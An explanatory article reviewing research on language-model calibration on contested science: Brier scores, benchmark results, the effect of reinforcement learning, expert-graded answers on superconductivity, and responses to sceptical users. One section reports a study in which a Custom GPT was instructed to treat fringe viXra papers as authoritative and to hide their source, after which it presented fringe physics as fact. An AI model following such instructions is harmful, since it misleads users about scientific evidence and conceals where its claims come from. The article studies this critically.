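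## How well does a model's confidence match the evidence on contested science?

A false claim does more harm when the model sounds sure of it. "Diet soda raises insulin by 23 percent" would mislead far more people than "A forum post says diet soda raises insulin by 23 percent, but researchers disagree". Calibration is the match between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. The usual ways of measuring it require known correct answers, which open scientific questions don't have.

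### Scoring confidence when the answers are known

A model is perfectly calibrated if 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. A common measure of confidence is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model states for its answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose three models each answer ten nutrition questions and get seven right.

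| Invented model | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.019 |

Model A's score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21. Model B would have scored better if it had stated 70 percent confidence, which matches its accuracy, so the Brier score discourages overstated confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Model A's calibration error is zero, although a user could not tell which three answers to distrust. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points out that the Brier score also penalises this failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) reports a separate measure of it because calibration error does not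 capture it.

### Measurements on current models

In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25 percent gives an average Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words from books and facts nobody could look up, so the results may not carry over to science.

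*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) comes closer, with confidence scores for individual claims about science, technology and geography.

| Model | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 17B | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The stated confidence of the two Gemini models was no more useful than giving every claim a 50 percent chance of being true, which would score 0.25. All five models are from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. The claims also had checkable answers, unlike claims still in dispute.

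A model may not act on its confidence estimates, even when they are good. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on tests that included two hard science exams. The models' calibration stayed about the same, but they failed to decline questions when the penalty was high enough that declining would have scored better on average than guessing.

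### What instruction tuning changes

Kalai and colleagues reprint a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but reinforcement learning weakened the match. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities because they lower the loss, whereas later training can reward a confident guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, April 2026) makes the same case against accuracy scores.

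Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and to give one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90 percent, the model loses nine points for each mistake. If it is 80 percent sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it does better by saying it doesn't know.

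The loss of calibration in GPT-4, a 2023 model, is not inevitable. The best models in *ConfidenceBench* are chat assistants that have been through this later training, and their stated confidence was informative. But those models stated their confidence as a number, while the GPT-4 comparison used the probabilities of the answer letters, so the two results measure different things.

### Popular falsehoods and perfect text prediction

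TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues published in 2022, was an early test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues cite it as evidence that models copy errors from their training text. Researchers still use its 817 questions, but it is not among the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed.

A high score on it would now be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public for years and a model may have trained on them. Success on common misconceptions would also be weak evidence of how a model handles an obscure claim like the soda figure.

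The estimate by Kalai and colleagues that base models invent birthdays even after error-free training builds on a theorem that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday appears only once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20 percent of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays have not appeared at all.
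2. A model that matches the overall distribution of text must therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to birthdays it has never read.
3. Nothing in the text points to the right date, so all but about one in 365 of these statements will be false.

Here, a "calibrated" model is one that generates statements about as often as they occur in real text, not one that reports its confidence accurately. A model can avoid hallucinations by saying "I don't know", but then it no longer matches the text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports an experiment in which deliberately making a model less calibrated reduced its false statements. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the theorem's original bound no longer guarantees any errors once the corpus is large enough, and derives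 new bounds to complement it.

The soda figure is a different problem because the text itself is wrong. Even a perfect text predictor's probabilities would match the evidence only if people wrote claims in proportion to the evidence for them. On an obscure question, a few confident posters may write most of the text.

### Three substitutes for an answer key

Researchers can't calculate a Brier score for a question that has no known correct answer. They can instead compare a model's confidence with expert opinion, the strength of the evidence, or an answer established later.

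Suppose 60 of 100 researchers think diet soda raises insulin, and a model gives the claim a probability of 90 percent. If each researcher's view is treated as the correct answer, the model's mean squared error is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. The lowest possible error is 0.24, which the model would get with a probability of 60 percent. This scoring rewards a model for matching the share of experts who believe a claim, but that share is not the probability that the claim is true, since all 60 might be relying on the same flawed trial.

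Grading the evidence avoids counting how many experts hold each view, but someone has to decide how much weight to give a large trial relative to several small ones. Two careful reviewers could grade the same evidence differently, and the model's measured calibration would then depend on which reviewer the tester chose.

Testers can again use the ordinary Brier score if they wait until a disputed question is answered. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could predict which research ideas would succeed. Before fine-tuning, they scored about 0.25, the same as giving each of two options a 50 percent chance. Fine-tuning improved the scores to between 0.16 and 0.21. This method only works for disputes that are eventually resolved, and testers must make sure the model has not already read the result.

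Asking a model the same question several times is not a good way to check its answer, because a model that has learned a popular error can repeat it every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. For six of the 17 wrong answers, all three extra samples repeated the error.

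### A dispute among physicists

High-temperature superconductors carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory cannot explain. Physicists have argued about the mechanism since the 1980s, which makes the subject a good test of how models handle real expert disagreement.

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, used GPT-5 mini to measure support for nine rival mechanisms. They started with about 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity and had the model score each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 to 5. About 5,400 papers supported at least one. The team then weighted the scores by citations and by how recently researchers had introduced the techniques in each paper:

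weighted support ∝ score × citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of technique in years)

A technique's weight halves about every 14 years. A paper with a score of 4, 1,000 citations and a 40-year-old technique gets a weight of about 540, while one with the same score, 100 citations and a five-year-old technique gets about 310. The weighting changed the apparent consensus, for example by raising support for a mechanism in copper-based superconductors that involves waves in the density of electric charge.

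The scores were fairly stable when Cheng and colleagues reworded the prompts, and varied most when they switched models. But stable scores show only that the method is consistent. The researchers acknowledge that citations do not establish truth and that their method cannot tell a supportive citation from a critical one. The scores measure how a model reads other people's papers, not how confident it is in its own answers.

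Experts can test this more directly by grading models' answers. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), specialists wrote 67 questions about superconductivity and graded six AI systems' answers without knowing which system wrote each one. One criterion was whether an answer gave several perspectives where physicists disagree. NotebookLM, a Google product that answered from 1,726 selected papers, did better on this than four chatbots that searched the open web.

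Some of NotebookLM's advantage in balance could come from its prompt rather than its better sources, because the researchers had instructed it to summarise the major points of view. A good collection of papers also did not prevent every error. Systems cited early evidence for one type of electron pairing without mentioning later work in the collection that had revised it.

The specialists also found that models presented speculation as consensus, usually in an authoritative tone. The models' answers date from December 2024, so they are better evidence of what the problem looks like than of how common it is now.

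### Questions that force a side

The format of a question can lead a model to express certainty it otherwise would not. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree, including unsolved scientific ones such as whether parallel universes exist. They tested five models on these questions in three roles: answering the question, judging two opposing answers, and debating the question before another copy of the model.

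The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but the prompt had included neutrality as an option. In an early trial without that option, GPT-4o often picked one of the two sides. On the unsolved scientific questions, all five models were less neutral when judging than when answering directly, even though they could declare a tie. For instance, when judging whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, they tended to choose "no".

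Developers use model judges to choose the better of two answers during preference tuning. If a judge prefers the answer that says diet soda raises insulin, tuning could teach another model to take that side, although neither model has any new evidence. Radharapu and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

Neutrality is also a crude target. A model that called every question debatable would get a perfect neutrality score, but it would be wrong about questions where the evidence clearly favours one side.

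### When a user doubts the consensus

A user's doubt is not evidence about the climate or vaccines, so it should not change a model's confidence. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, July 2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, with prompts that ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. Cheon measured how often the answers used language that asserted the consensus, hedged or presented two sides. The table shows the change in consensus-asserting language on climate questions between neutral and strongly sceptical prompts.

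| Model | Change | Cheon's name for the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.119 | Reactive assertion |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.054 | Surface hedging |
| Mistral 7B | +0.002 | Non-response |

Llama's rate nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's answers became softer in tone but kept the same position, and Mistral's barely changed. None of the models shifted to presenting climate science as an even debate.

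Llama's consensus-asserting language rose by 0.133 when a sceptical user repeated a climate myth, but fell by 0.050 when the myth was about vaccines. This reversal is small and based on counts of certain phrases. On a combined measure of assertion, hedging and two-sided language, the user's doubt had almost no overall effect on Llama's vaccine answers. The scores a judge gave the answers, from 0 to 3, also barely differed between neutral and sceptical prompts, so the models mainly changed how forcefully they stated the consensus.

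Cheon also looked for signs of the user's doubt in the models' internal activations. Simple classifiers could perfectly separate neutral from sceptical prompts in Llama and Qwen, but reached only 72 percent accuracy in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's answers were steady because the model barely encoded the doubt. When the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, however, Mistral began to assert the consensus more strongly. Llama's rebuttals of myths also became firmer, but its plain statements of fact became weaker. These longer conversations covered few questions, and the three models are much smaller than leading commercial ones.

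### Fringe physics without new training

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, April 2026) introduces the word "malignment" for adjusting a model to promote controversial views instead of suppressing them. The researchers used OpenAI's Custom GPT feature, which lets a user add documents and instructions to an existing model, in this case GPT-5.1. They did not change the model's weights, although the title might suggest that fringe papers had corrupted its training.

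They made two versions, one on gravitational waves and one on the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website that hosts alternative theories. The instructions told the model to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten.

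Ordinary GPT-5.1 averaged 7.9 on six questions about gravitational waves, while the fringe version averaged 1.4. The expert answer to whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant was "we don't know yet", but the fringe version said yes and listed ten theories.

The experiment therefore changed both the sources and the prompt. Collins and colleagues do not report results for the papers without the instructions, so it is unclear whether the model would have accepted the fringe theories if it had been free to compare them with mainstream physics. They also assume, without testing it, that non-specialists would find the answers convincing.

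They suggest that a change in the balance of online discussion could shift models' answers without deliberate interference. Their experiment offers no evidence for or against this claim about training. The practical danger they demonstrated is that someone with ten papers and a few hours can build a chatbot that presents fringe physics as fact and hides its source.

### False balance and false certainty

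On contested science, a model can present a settled question as an even debate (false balance) or an open question as settled (false certainty).

The Brier score can treat underconfidence and overconfidence as equally bad. Suppose the evidence justifies 99 percent confidence that vaccines do not cause autism, and 50 percent confidence that diet soda raises insulin. A model that assigns 50 percent to the vaccine claim and one that assigns 99 percent to the soda claim are both off by 49 points, and each error adds (0.99 − 0.50)² = 0.24 to the model's expected score.

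False doubt can do more harm than false certainty. A parent who reads that the vaccine question is open may leave a child unprotected, while someone who gives up diet soda needlessly loses little, unless they switch to sugary drinks. On other questions, such as whether an untested drug is safe, false certainty could be more dangerous.

These studies offer more evidence of false certainty than of false balance. The specialists in Guo and colleagues' study saw speculation presented as consensus, Radharapu and colleagues' model judges took sides on unsolved questions, and Cheon found no shift toward false balance. An obscure unsourced claim is also more likely to lead to false certainty than to false balance, because little other text competes with it.

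Telling a model to hedge more in general could reduce false certainty but increase false balance. Even the specialists who valued multiple perspectives thought NotebookLM sometimes offered too many. Developers therefore need to test a model on both settled and open questions and check that its confidence differs between them.

### Does unsourced text cause the miscalibration?

None of these studies shows that confident unsourced claims in training text make models miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues write that models confuse speculation with consensus "presumably because they are trained using unvetted internet content", but they did not test this. The chatbots in their study also searched the web, so they could have picked up the speculation while answering.

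The closest evidence comes from Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They asked open models to answer a question and then state the probability that the answer was right. For each response, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability. They then used gradients to estimate which texts had more influence on the stated confidence:

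ratio = comparisons won by texts about the question ÷ comparisons won by texts about confidence

For OLMo 2 13B, texts about the question won only 44 percent of comparisons, a ratio of wins to losses of 0.78. The ratios for two 7-billion-parameter models were 1.42 and 1.16. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar suggestion that stated confidence imitates the language of the training text.

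The ratio for OLMo 2 13B fell only from 0.78 to 0.75 when the researchers left the stated probability out of the calculation. They interpret this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the ratio mostly reflects the question and the wording of the request, and does little to explain why the model gave a particular probability. The researchers did not remove any texts and retrain a model to check. Their "confidence" texts also resembled requests for a probability, not posts making unsourced claims.

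Reinforcement learning is another possible cause, since GPT-4 lost calibration at that stage, after it had been trained on web text. Consistent errors in training text could also contribute, because models can prefer a false claim that always takes the same form nearly as often as the true one. But an experiment showing that preference does not show that models will also state the false claim with too much confidence. Testing that would require training models on the same claims with and without sources, then comparing their stated confidence with the confidence the evidence supports.
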